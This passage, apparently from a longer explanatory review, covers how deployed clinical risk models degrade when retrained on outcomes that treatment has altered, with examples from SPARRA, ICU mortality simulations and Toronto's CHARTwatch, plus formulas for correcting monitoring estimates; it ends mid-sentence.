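A randomly chosen hold-out set lets analysts observe people's risk without the model. Doctors treat the people in this set as usual, with every treatment still available. At each update, the analysts fit the new model only to data from these people, then use it for everyone outside the next hold-out set. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, recommend gathering the hold-out data as late as possible before each update, so that the data are recent when the new score goes into use.

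In the example where the score settles, suppose the service holds out 100 of every 1,000 patients. Sixty of them are admitted, and the analysts correctly estimate the risk at 0.60. Doctors see that score for the other 900 patients, of whom 42%, or 378, are admitted. The total is 438 admissions, compared with 462 under naive updating. The hold-out set reduces admissions as long as it contains less than about 23% of the patients. With the threshold rule, the total is 240, compared with an average of 400.

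Keeping the first score forever would do even better in both examples, because nothing else in them changes. A hold-out set is justified only if the risks drift enough to make updating necessary. That drift may be slow. In Scotland, Liley, Bohner and colleagues fitted a test model to 2014 data and found no significant loss of performance when they used it to make fresh predictions up to May 2017.

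Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reject one alternative to withholding scores, which is to fit the new model only to patients who received a score but no treatment. Suppose 100 patients have a risk of 60%, and a doctor who sees their scores treats the 80 who look most ill. If only six of the other 20 have an admission, a model fitted to those 20 will put the risk at 30%, because the doctor selected them for reasons that the score does not include. This method also excludes patients whom the doctor would have treated without any score, although the analysts want to estimate risk under usual care, which includes that treatment.

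Records of treatment do not solve this, because they rarely show why a doctor acted. A GP may see a high score and phone the patient more often. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that most British health services lack the data systems to record such responses.

The score can still affect hold-out patients indirectly. A GP who sees scores for most patients may learn which features produce a high score and use that knowledge when treating hold-out patients. A service can reduce this effect by holding out whole practices or regions, so that each GP sees scores for either all of their patients or none of them.

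### How many people to hold out

A small hold-out set produces an inaccurate model, and a large one leaves many people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for a population of N people as

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where n is the size of the hold-out set. The average cost per person without a score is k₁, and k₂(n) is the average cost per person with a score that analysts fitted to n people. Cost can mean the number of cases of a disease, or include the expense of treatment.

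They prove that the hold-out set has a single best size under fairly mild conditions. Usual care must not depend on its size. A score based on very little data must do worse than usual care, and one based on enough data must do better. Each additional person must also improve the score by less than the one before.

The best size is easy to find if k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost with a perfect score and a/n is the extra cost of errors. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

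n = √(aN / (k₁ − c)).

A country with four times as many patients therefore needs a hold-out set only twice as large, so the share of people who go without a score shrinks as the population grows.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N was about 400,000. Doctors would give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest scores. The best hold-out size was 10,271 women (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6% of the total. A second method with fewer assumptions gave 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same for both sizes (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little near the optimum. If in doubt, a service should choose the larger size, because the expected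 number of cases can rise steeply when the hold-out set is too small. The researchers used simulated data because they did not have the original records.

They also compared strategies for very large populations. If a service never updates its score, or updates it naively, the excess harm grows in proportion to the population size, N. With a hold-out set and suitably frequent updates, it grows only as N to the power 2/3, so a population eight times as large has four times the excess harm. However, the main proof assumes that the harm from a score is proportional to its squared distance from the risk without the model. That is a reasonable approximation for many uses, but a less accurate score can sometimes do more good, as in the two-group example, where a wrong score prevented more admissions than a settled one.

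### Is it fair to withhold a score?

One obvious objection to a hold-out set is that the people in it lose something that could help them, for the benefit of others. Doctors have a duty to use the available information for the patient in front of them. This objection usually doesn't apply to a randomised trial, because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues concede that withholding an established score can't be defended this way. The service has a reason to use the score only if it helps patients, in which case withholding it puts people in the hold-out set at a disadvantage.

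Their reply is that the other options also harm people. The errors of an outdated or naively updated score affect the whole population and may grow with time, while a hold-out set limits the loss to a small group whose members can still have any treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that it can be unethical not to use one. (The two papers share two authors, Aslett and Liley, so they are not independent endorsements.)

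Asking for consent would answer part of the objection, but volunteers differ from other people, so a model fitted to them could be wrong for everyone else. Choosing whole regions at random ensures that neighbours get the same care, but care then differs between regions. Chislett and colleagues prefer random selection without individual consent where the risk is low, but warn that it could damage trust in the health service.

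The reply is convincing for a score like SPARRA, which predicts admission over a whole year, because GPs have other information and a missing score will rarely cause immediate harm. It is much weaker for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its predictions for hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff to possible sepsis. Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out set there a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. But prompt treatment can also contaminate the labels most in this setting. They assume that the alerts help patients. If nobody has established that, withholding alerts at random is an ordinary trial, and the case against it is less clear.

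Liley, Bohner and colleagues proposed a solution for SPARRA that doesn't require withholding any patient's score. GPs would receive the higher of the version 3 and version 4 scores. Ideally, a GP would act on version 3 first and then on version 4, because version 4 estimates the risk that remains after GPs have responded to version 3. The researchers judged this impractical and proposed the higher score as a substitute. Using it slightly reduces accuracy on the recorded outcomes, but prevents a patient's score from falling just because GPs have been helping similar patients.

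Showing GPs the higher of the two versions' scores still does not recover the risk patients would have without the model. Suppose version 3 gives a group of patients a 60% risk, and GPs respond by lowering their actual risk by 30% of its value. If the risk without the model has since risen to 80%, version 4 will estimate 56%. If it has fallen to 40%, version 4 will estimate 28%. GPs will see 60% in both cases, so the new model does not change these patients' score even though their risk has changed.

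## Retraining hospital mortality and deterioration models: simulations and a Toronto hospital

Liley and colleagues simulated their patients and assumed how doctors would respond to a score, so their results show how retraining can fail but not how much accuracy a real hospital would lose. Other researchers have tried to estimate that loss from hospital records. They train a model on old records, suppose that doctors used it on later patients, and change some of those patients' outcome labels to match what would have happened in that case. They then retrain the model on the altered labels and compare it with one trained on the original labels.

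The result of retraining depends on which labels the interventions change and how many. The earliest of these hospital simulations covered only self-fulfilling predictions, which Balcarcel and colleagues call positive feedback loops.

### Doctors who believe a false prediction of death

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) ran a simulation using data from about 31,000 intensive-care stays at one American hospital between 1996 and 2019. Roughly one patient in ten died. The simulated model sometimes predicts death for a patient who would survive with treatment. If the doctor believes the prediction, the patient gets palliative care instead and dies, so the label changes from "survived" to "died". No other labels change. The simulation therefore assumes that every patient who would survive with treatment would die without it, and that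 all other patients would die either way.

The first model wrongly predicts death for 20% of survivors. After each update, the researchers reset the threshold to keep this false positive rate at 20%, as measured on all the labels collected so far. But some of the new "deaths" are patients whom doctors gave up on because the model predicted they would die, so the true rate is higher than 20% and rises with further updates. If doctors always follow the model, the rate grows uncontrollably. The AUROC of a logistic regression hardly changes, because the model still ranks patients in much the same order.

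Yearly updates improved a random forest when the labels were clean, but with contaminated labels the updated model did worse than one left unchanged since 1997. Refitting on the latest year alone, which earlier work on this hospital's data had recommended as the quickest way to adapt to change, was among the worst methods. Keeping all the old records slowed the decline.

The false positive rate also rose more slowly when Adam and colleagues simulated doctors who followed the model for 50% to 90% of patients and used their own judgement for the rest. In another version, doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate on the original, clean records rose. This helped with one type of model but not with the random forest. The random forest's threshold kept rising, so it made fewer false predictions of death on the original records, and the simulated doctors trusted it more.

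These runs are a worst case, as the researchers acknowledge. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die and 900 would survive. If doctors believed every false prediction of death, 180 of those 900 would die too. Deaths would nearly triple, and the hospital would presumably investigate before retraining any model.

In a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) mostly assumed fully automated decisions, but they also tested cases where only some of the model's errors changed the labels. One model had a 20% false positive rate, and half of its errors changed a label. It declined less than a model with a 10% rate whose errors all changed labels, although both began with about the same number of wrong labels. This is probably because half of the wrongly flagged survivors in the first case keep their correct labels, so the next model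 can learn from them, whereas in the second case no flagged patient is recorded as surviving.

More complex neural networks declined faster than simple models when the false positive rate was 20%, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Frequent updating made little difference if developers kept all the old data, but was harmful if they discarded older records.

Neither paper covers correct predictions that lead doctors to prevent the outcome, the case that matters most for a warning system. Adam and colleagues deliberately exclude this case, calling it a different phenomenon that needs different methods.

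### Preventing one predicted death in twenty

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated that case in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), which appeared in a medical journal the following year. They used records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from the same American hospital and from five facilities of the Mount Sinai system in New York.

Vaid and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of correct predictions of a bad outcome that lead staff to change a patient's care. The effective intervention rate is the share in which that change also prevents the outcome, so it combines adherence with how well treatment works. An effective rate of 5% could mean that staff act on every correct warning and succeed in one case out of 20, or that they act on half of the warnings and succeed in one out of ten of those. The simulation treats both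 the same. Vaid and colleagues tried values from 0% to 75%.

In their first scenario, they divided the records into ten periods. They trained a mortality model on one period, applied it to the next, changed the labels of patients it would have helped to save from died to survived, and retrained it. Each time, they reset the threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths. With an effective intervention rate of only 5%, the model had an AUROC of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.27 after the first retraining, compared with 0.82 and 0.44 for a model trained on unaltered labels.

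HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* gives the published range for this scenario as a 9% to 39% relative loss of specificity after one retraining. The fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is 17 percentage points, or 39% of the starting value. Among 900 survivors, it would raise the number of false alarms from about 500 to about 660.

That first retraining was worse than most. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at a rate of 5% and to 0.41 at a rate of 50%. Most of the decline came in the first two or three rounds. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as expected when the records don't show which deaths were prevented.

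Prevention may not be the main cause of the loss, however. The simulation also assumes that 1% of patients correctly predicted to survive die of neglect, because staff give them less attention. This rate is low, but it applies to a large group. For example, with 1,000 admissions, 100 deaths, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 0.44, preventing 5% of the 90 correctly predicted deaths changes four or five labels. Neglect among the 396 patients correctly left unflagged changes another four.

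Those four matter more because they have low scores. The records now contain about 14 deaths below the threshold instead of ten, and the model has to flag four of them to reach 90% sensitivity again. If deaths are equally common at every score below the threshold, the developers must lower the threshold until the model flags 29% of the previously unflagged patients. Specificity then falls to about 0.31, even if the model ranks everyone as before. Without neglect, the same calculation gives a specificity of 0.42. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining can impair a model with little or no neglect, but their main results include neglect.

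### Models that interfere with each other

Using one model can also contaminate the labels for a different model that the hospital has not built yet. In the second scenario, doctors use a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and developers later train a new model to predict death. The simulation assumes that preventing a kidney injury would also have prevented any death within 72 hours of it.

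The training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, 18 of these deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. At 50%, 185 deaths disappeared and specificity fell to 0.54. These are relative losses of 8% and 15%. The AUROC never fell by more than about three points.

The assumption overstates the kidney model's effect on deaths, since some of these patients would have died of the illness that damaged their kidneys. But Vaid and colleagues point out that several models can affect the same outcome. Death can also follow sepsis or pneumonia, and a hospital may have a warning model for each. A developer who finds that the hospital has never used a mortality model could wrongly conclude that no model has influenced its death records.

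The third scenario is about interference between two models' predictions rather than contaminated labels. A kidney-injury model and a mortality model make predictions for the same patients, and doctors act on some of these predictions in random order. Acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, so the simulation counts the other model's prediction as no longer valid. Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that are both valid and correct.

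| Predictions acted on | Effective accuracy, kidney injury | Effective accuracy, death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.44 | about 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The published losses range from 1% to 28%, and the large losses occur only when doctors act on most predictions. How well the treatment works does not affect these figures. The simulation can count a prediction as invalid when it is still right, because giving a patient fluids for their kidneys may barely change their risk of death. The upper figures are therefore probably too high. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating all of a patient's predictions whenever their care changes, which would limit this problem but would not fix the labels.

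### A warning system in Toronto

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a warning system called CHARTwatch throughout its general internal medicine ward since October 2020. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Every hour, CHARTwatch uses each patient's age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk of deterioration, which means death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. If a patient becomes high-risk, the system alerts the doctors and the nurse in charge by phone. On an average day, the ward has about 84 patients and the system sends two or three alerts.

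According to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), a senior member of staff assesses the patient immediately after an alert, and nurses check on them every one to two hours. Pou-Prom and colleagues measured adherence by checking whether nurses took vital signs about every four hours over the next day. Nurses did so after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% a year later.

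Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated whether fewer patients died by comparing admissions to the ward from November 2020 to June 2022 with those from earlier years, weighting the patients to make the two groups similar. They also examined patients in the hospital's cardiology, respirology and nephrology services, whose staff did not receive alerts. They calculated afterwards what the system would have predicted for these patients and for those from earlier years.

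| Deaths outside palliative care | Before | After | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward with alerts, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| Ward with alerts, high-risk patients | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46–1.02) |
| Other units, all patients | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| Other units, high-risk patients | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60–1.59) |

The fairest comparison is between the change on the ward and the change in the other units, since both cover the same years. It gives a relative risk of 0.79, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.24. The alerts may well have saved lives, but these data are also compatible with no effect.

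The SGEM (2024), a podcast that reviews emergency-medicine research, noted that the main result would have lost statistical significance if seven patients' outcomes had been different. Part of the study also took place during the pandemic, when the hospital had almost no influenza patients. Four of the researchers had helped invent CHARTwatch and could later acquire a stake in the company that bought it.

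Another reason for caution is that patients admitted after the alerts began may have been less ill to begin with. Unity Health Toronto reports 1,656 high-risk patients among 9,626 admissions before the alerts (17%) and 482 among 4,023 afterwards (12%). The alerts can hardly explain this drop, since a patient must already have a high score to trigger one. Verma and colleagues' weighting may have only partly corrected for the difference.

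### One hundred alerts

Pou-Prom and colleagues had warned that retraining CHARTwatch might make it worse, because staff were trying to prevent the outcomes it would learn from. Adam and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a silent trial, in which a model runs without showing anyone its predictions, can't measure this effect. Two of them later joined the Toronto researchers to study CHARTwatch in use.

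The result was a 2025 conference poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. No full paper seems to have followed. The researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts to judge how often an alert had prevented deterioration. They then simulated retraining with several effective intervention rates, of which 10% came closest to what they had seen on the ward. At that rate, each retraining lowered AUROC by less than two percentage points, but the losses added up over time.

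The loss of two points was simulated, and nobody has retrained the live system to measure it. Only the effective intervention rate was observed. The simulation also assumed that the model flags 70% of patients who deteriorate, whereas Pou-Prom and colleagues found that it had classed 57% of such patients as high-risk.

The 10% estimate is uncertain because it rests on few cases. About 26% of the patients with alerts in the first 19 months died or went to intensive care. If the same was true of these 100, and alerts prevented one deterioration in ten, about 29 patients would have deteriorated without an alert, and staff prevented about three of those deteriorations. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 2% to 27%, before allowing for mistakes in judging what would have happened. It is also not entirely clear from the poster whether the 10% refers to patients who would have deteriorated or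 to all 100. If alerts prevented deterioration in 10% of all 100, the effective intervention rate would be 10 out of 36, or 28%.

Verma and colleagues' evaluation also suggests a higher rate. The relative risk of 0.69 among high-risk patients means 31% fewer deaths than expected, although the interval runs from 54% fewer to 2% more. Their outcome excludes transfers to intensive care, so the two estimates may differ.

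The survey helps explain why the rate might be low. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the 100 alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They had probably begun to act before the alerts they expected, and were less likely to act on those they disagreed with. But reading an alert can influence a clinician's opinion. Adam and colleagues recommended in 2022 that researchers record a doctor's view both before and immediately after the prediction, for a random sample of patients.

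Alerts can also contaminate the Toronto labels in the opposite direction. A transfer to intensive care counts as deterioration, but staff decide whether to make one. If an alert prompts them to transfer a patient who would have recovered on the ward, the records will show a correct prediction. The system also sends the palliative care team a daily list of new high-risk patients, and its developers counted transfer to palliative care as an outcome when they trained it. An effective intervention rate doesn't include outcomes that alerts cause, because it counts only those that staff prevented.

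### Why the estimates differ so much

The low effective intervention rate does not by itself explain the small loss in Toronto, because Vaid and colleagues found a much larger loss at an even lower rate. Multiplying the rate by the share of cases that the model flags gives the share of all bad outcomes that disappear from the records. In Vaid and colleagues' mildest simulation, that share was 4.5% (5% of 90%), and AUROC fell by eight points. In the Toronto simulation, it was 7% (10% of 70%), and AUROC fell by less than two points.

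Varying the effective intervention rate within the earlier simulation suggests another cause. Raising the rate from 5% to 50% lowered average specificity by seven points, from 0.48 to 0.41. At that pace, the first 5% would have lowered it by less than one point, but the drop was 12 points. Neglect is a likely reason for this large initial drop, because Vaid and colleagues kept it at 1% whatever the intervention rate. The Toronto poster does not list neglect as something its simulations varied.

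Neglect can't explain everything. Specificity changed similarly in the second scenario, falling five points after only 18 deaths disappeared, even though neglect there affected only patients whose kidney injury the first model had missed. Chance may have contributed, because specificity at 90% sensitivity depends on a small number of deaths with low scores, and Vaid and colleagues report large fluctuations between updates.

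The rate has a more predictable effect on calibration. Suppose 30 out of 100 patients of the kind that trigger alerts would deteriorate without one. If staff prevent 10% of these cases, a model trained only on the new records will estimate the risk at 27%. The estimate will be 21% if they prevent 30%, and 15% if they prevent 50%. These patients probably still rank above most others on the ward, so the AUROC may fall very little while the predicted risk falls by up to half. We can therefore infer little about this kind of error from the Toronto result of less than two points.

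It is also uncertain whether performance losses add up over repeated retraining. They did in the Toronto simulations, but Vaid and colleagues saw performance level off. One plausible cause of a growing loss is that contaminated records make up a larger share of the training data at each update.

A hospital also has to consider how much performance a model could lose if it is never updated. In the five-year simulation in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUROC of a model that was never updated fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. If each yearly retraining lowered the AUROC by 0.01, five of them would do about as much damage as never updating, and at 0.02 each they would do about twice as much. The comparison is rough, because the two models predict different things and retraining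 would also correct for drift.

Balcarcel and colleagues observe that few intensive-care models have improved outcomes. If so, most of them have probably prevented too few bad outcomes to contaminate many labels. Retraining may therefore be fairly safe at a hospital only because its alerts rarely help patients.

### Dropping patients who stayed well after an alert

Colacci and colleagues propose removing suspect labels before retraining. They would exclude every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert may be why they stayed well. Their simulations suggest that this may reduce the damage.

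But this repair removes far more correct labels than wrong ones. If 30 of 100 patients with alerts would have deteriorated without intervention and staff saved three of them, 73 stay well. The repair drops all 73, although 70 of them would have stayed well anyway. That leaves only the 27 patients with alerts who deteriorated, and a model trained on these data alone would learn that such patients always deteriorate.

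Adding records from before the alerts began reduces the error. The table assumes equal numbers of patients from before and after the alerts began, and a true risk of 30% for those who trigger alerts.

| Effective intervention rate | Wrong labels per 100 alerts | True false alarms per 100 alerts | Risk learned if nobody is dropped | Risk learned after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 70 | 28.5% | 45% |
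| 30% | 9 | 70 | 25.5% | 42% |
| 50% | 15 | 70 | 22.5% | 39% |

At Toronto's estimated rate, doing nothing understates the risk by 1.5 points, while the repair overstates it by 15. The repair is more accurate only if staff prevent more than about 55% of the deteriorations. It may still improve the AUROC, the measure used in the poster, because it keeps these patients at the top of the ranking. But the inflated risks would produce more false alerts unless the developers also raised the alert threshold, and clinicians had asked for no more than about two false alerts for each correct one.

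In 2020 Adam and colleagues tested a different rule, which drops every patient the model flags, whatever their outcome. This distorts the data less, because removal depends only on the model's inputs and the labels of the remaining patients are unaffected. The rule came closest to an ideal method that removes only the wrong labels. But it gives developers no new data on high-risk patients, so they must rely on old records for them, even if treatment has changed since. Dropping flagged patients also raised the AUROC when there was no feedback loop, so an improvement after removal does not prove that the removed labels were contaminated.

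Three methods for flagging records likely to have the wrong label worked poorly when Adam and colleagues tested them in 2022. The methods often found labels that the researchers had changed at random, but labels changed by the model's own errors were harder to detect. On a set of credit records, none of them did better than chance.

Vaid and colleagues removed only patients for whom staff had acted on a prediction, which keeps many of the genuine false alarms in the data. This mostly restored one measure of accuracy but not specificity. They also tried telling the new model which patients staff had acted on, but it relied too heavily on that information and did worse on later patients. Both methods require a record of which predictions changed a patient's care, and they say hospitals commonly install models without auditing how staff use them. Without such a record, the outcome label of any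 patient the model flagged may be corrupted.

Pou-Prom and colleagues also mention training on a proxy label, so that high-risk patients still count as high-risk when they stay well. The proxy could be an urgent treatment, for instance. But a false alarm that led to the treatment would then count as a true case. A hold-out set would avoid this, but it would mean withholding warnings from some patients.

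## Measuring a hospital warning model when treatment hides its successes

Before a hospital retrains a warning model, it needs to know whether the model has become less accurate. The usual check compares recent alerts with recorded outcomes, so a model looks worse the more often staff act on its alerts and prevent what it predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how accurate the alerts would have been if staff had never seen them. It calls the treatments that hide a model's successes "confounding medical interventions". *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) prefers "interfering" to "confounding", because a prediction does not strictly confound the relation between treatment and outcome.

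### An unchanged model whose AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.24

Ansari and colleagues first demonstrated the problem using a published model that predicts deterioration in patients on general wards. They altered health records in two steps. If the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, they added one to the record with a chosen probability. If that patient had deteriorated, they changed the outcome to "did not deteriorate" with a second probability, which represents how well the intervention works.

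The model's scores stayed the same, but as both probabilities rose towards 1, its measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value (PPV) across all alert thresholds, fell from 0.36 to zero. *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (NEJM AI, 2025) first reported these results.

An AUROC of 0.24 is much worse than chance, which can happen when treatment prevents the deteriorations that a model predicts. In the 1,000-patient example, the model flags 80 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate. If treatment saved all 80, the only recorded deteriorations would be the 20 that the model missed. The AUROC would fall from 0.83 to 0.40 because every recorded case would have a low score. Real wards are unlikely to come near this extreme. At an effective intervention rate of 10%, the closest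 match to what researchers saw in Toronto, the AUROC in the example falls only to 0.82 and the PPV falls from 40% to 36%.

In a separate simulation of a million patients and 100 clinicians who differed in how readily they used the alerts, Ansari and colleagues gradually increased the weight that clinicians gave to an alert. By the time the share of patients receiving the intervention had risen by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured PPV was about 65% below. A true sensitivity of 80% would be measured as 48%, and a true PPV of 40% would be measured as 14%.

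Those figures depend on the paper's settings, under which the treatment divides the median patient's odds of a bad outcome by about 1,000. Few hospital treatments are that effective, so the same rise in treatment would usually cause a smaller bias on a real ward.

### Working back to the outcomes without the model

Let D mean that a patient deteriorates and A that the model sends an alert. With the model in use, the hospital's records show P(D), the share of patients who deteriorate, and P(A), the share who have alerts. They also show P(D | A) and P(D | no A), the shares who deteriorate among patients with and without alerts. They do not show P₀(D), the share who would have deteriorated without the model.

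The difference between the two rates is the causal effect of the model:

CE(M) = P(D) − P₀(D).

In the 1,000-patient example this is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, because using the model prevents 40 deteriorations. A real hospital can't do this subtraction, so Ansari and colleagues calculate CE(M) from the effect of the treatment instead.

If a patient would receive the treatment both with and without the model, or in neither case, the model makes no difference to that patient, provided that it affects outcomes only through treatment. Patients who are treated only because of the model gain the treatment's benefit, while those who miss out because of the model, perhaps because staff are busy with someone who had an alert, lose it.

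Nobody can tell which patients are which, but the calculation doesn't require it. Analysts add up the treatment's effect on everyone who receives it now and subtract its effect on everyone who received it before. Patients who would be treated either way cancel out, which leaves

CE(M) = CE(I | treated now) × P(treated now) − CE(I | treated before) × P(treated before).

Here CE(I) is the average change in risk that the intervention causes among the patients who receive it. In the example, suppose nobody received the treatment before the model was introduced. Staff now treat 200 patients and prevent 40 deteriorations, so the treatment lowers their average risk by 20 percentage points and CE(M) is −0.20 × 0.20 = −0.04. If 50 of the unflagged patients had received the treatment both before and after the model was introduced, with the same average benefit, CE(M) would still be −0.20 × 0.25 + 0.20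 × 0.05 = −0.04.

The next step relies on the assumption that the model changes care only through its alerts. Patients without alerts then have the same outcomes as they would have had without the model, so all the prevented deteriorations must be among the patients with alerts. Spreading them over the alerts gives the corrected PPV:

PPV = P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A).

The other formulas follow from the same reasoning:

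Sensitivity = 1 − P(D | no A) × P(no A) / [P(D) − CE(M)]

Specificity = [1 − P(D | no A)] × P(no A) / [1 − P(D) + CE(M)]

Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who stay well. It equals 1 − P(D | no A) and needs no correction.

| Measure | From the records | Corrected calculation | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.04 / 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity | 0.67 | 1 − 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.80 |
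| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.90 | 0.87 |
| NPV | 0.975 | 1 − 0.025 | 0.975 |

The correction helps a hospital work out why its recorded PPV has changed. Suppose the recorded PPV falls from 20% to 15% the following year. If staff have become better at treating these patients and now prevent 50 deteriorations, CE(M) is −0.05 and the corrected PPV is still 40%. If they still prevent 40, the corrected PPV is 35%, so the model has become less accurate.

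Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas in four simulated situations. In the simplest, the hospital introduces a new treatment together with the model. In the other three, the treatment already exists, and the researchers add complications: some patients lose it because of the model, and a new biomarker also changes who gets it. The corrected sensitivity, specificity and PPV stayed close to the true values in all four.

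The formulas correct the totals but not the individual labels. In the example, the hospital still doesn't know which 40 flagged patients the treatment saved. It can use the corrected totals to judge the old model fairly, but not as outcome labels for training a new one.

### Errors in the estimated treatment effect

The correction depends on knowing how well the treatment works, which is hard to learn from hospital records. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so treated patients may do worse than untreated ones even if the treatment helps. Ansari and colleagues suggest drawing a causal diagram to identify everything that influences both treatment and outcome, then adjusting for those factors, for example by weighting patients according to their probability of treatment. This adjustment fails if the records omit an important factor, and analysts cannot check whether they do.

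Suppose the treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points, but analysts estimate that it lowers risk by only 10. They will calculate a CE(M) of −0.02 and a PPV of 30% instead of the true 40%. If the treated patients were so ill that the treatment appears to raise risk by 5 points, the corrected PPV will be 15%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 20%.

If the estimate is equally wrong for patients treated before and after the model's introduction, the size of the resulting error in PPV is

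error in the treatment effect × additional treatments / alerts.

In the example, each alert leads to one additional treatment, so the whole error carries over. It would be half as large if staff treated only half of the flagged patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that the error almost disappears when capacity limits treatment, as with transfers to an intensive-care unit that is always full, because alerts can then change who gets a bed but not how many patients do.

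The method uses a treatment effect that doesn't depend on the model, so analysts can estimate it before the hospital starts using the model, or from a period when treatment decisions were easier to study. They need to estimate it again only if the effect changes.

The correction is also unstable when alerts are rare, because the PPV formula divides by P(A). If a model flags five patients in 1,000, an error of 0.001 in CE(M) changes the estimated PPV by 20 percentage points. This is why the estimated precision-recall curves varied most in the simulations.

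### Influence outside the alerts

The NPV can go uncorrected only if patients without alerts receive the same care as before. Two of the four simulated situations violated this assumption because clinicians were less likely to treat patients without alerts. The estimates were still close to the true values in those two situations, but they may not be in others.

Vaid and colleagues assumed a 1% rate of neglect, which would add about eight deteriorations to the 20 among unflagged patients in the 1,000-patient example. Even if analysts knew the model's net effect exactly, the formulas would give a PPV of 36% instead of 40% and a sensitivity of 72% instead of 80%. Conversely, if doctors see every patient's score and also treat some patients just below the alert threshold, fewer unflagged patients may deteriorate, making the NPV look better than it is.

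Treatment of unflagged patients may also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose a new blood test leads doctors to treat some patients without alerts, and deteriorations among unflagged patients fall from 20 to 10. If analysts allow for the combined effect of the model and the blood test but use the new figure for unflagged patients, they will get a sensitivity of 90%. Ansari and colleagues avoid this by using the rate among unflagged patients from before the model was introduced, which brings the estimate back to 80%.

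But this repair can hide a real decline. Suppose the model used to miss 20 of every 100 patients who would deteriorate without it, and now misses 40. The repaired formula still uses 20, so it gives a sensitivity of 80% when the true figure is 60%. Analysts therefore need some evidence that the model isn't missing more patients than before.

Drawing a full ROC curve requires the same calculation at every threshold, which creates a related problem. Suppose a stricter threshold would have flagged only 100 of the 200 patients who had alerts, including 50 of the 80 who would have deteriorated. Staff also treated the other 100 and prevented 15 of the 30 deteriorations among them. The formula assumes that all prevented cases scored above the stricter threshold, so it gives a sensitivity of 65% instead of 50%. Ansari and colleagues report that they recovered the true curves in their simulations,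 but the formulas do not guarantee this for thresholds above the one that triggers alerts.

The method also requires a binary outcome and a single prediction for each patient or hospital stay. The single-prediction requirement excludes many of the systems for which the method would be most useful, including CHARTwatch and the Epic Sepsis Model, because they keep updating their predictions. An alert on Tuesday may lead to treatment that changes the patient's blood pressure, and therefore the score, on Wednesday. Staff also respond to a CHARTwatch alert in several ways, so analysts have no single treatment whose effect they could estimate. Ansari and colleagues leave repeated predictions to future research.

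### Monitoring patients who were not treated

Checking the model only against patients who received no additional treatment can mislead, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. A hospital might try this to avoid the problem, since these patients' outcomes show what happens without the treatment. But these patients mostly have low scores, and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less.

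Suppose doctors at first treat half of the 200 flagged patients, chosen at random. The untreated group consists of the 800 unflagged patients, 20 of whom deteriorate, and 100 flagged patients, 60 of whom stay well. The model misclassifies 80 of these 900 patients, or 8.9%. A year later, doctors trust the model more and treat 180 of the flagged patients. The untreated group now has only 20 flagged patients, 12 of whom stay well, so the error rate is 32 out of 820, or 3.9%, less than half what it was, although the model hasn't changed. If doctors' trust then fell again, the error rate would rise and the hospital might investigate a fault that doesn't exist.

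The PPV among untreated patients is 40% in both years, because it covers only patients with alerts. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues generalise this. They recommend monitoring conditional measures, such as how often patients with a given score deteriorate, because a change in the mix of scores does not affect them. They prove that a hospital can monitor untreated patients in this way if either of two conditions holds:

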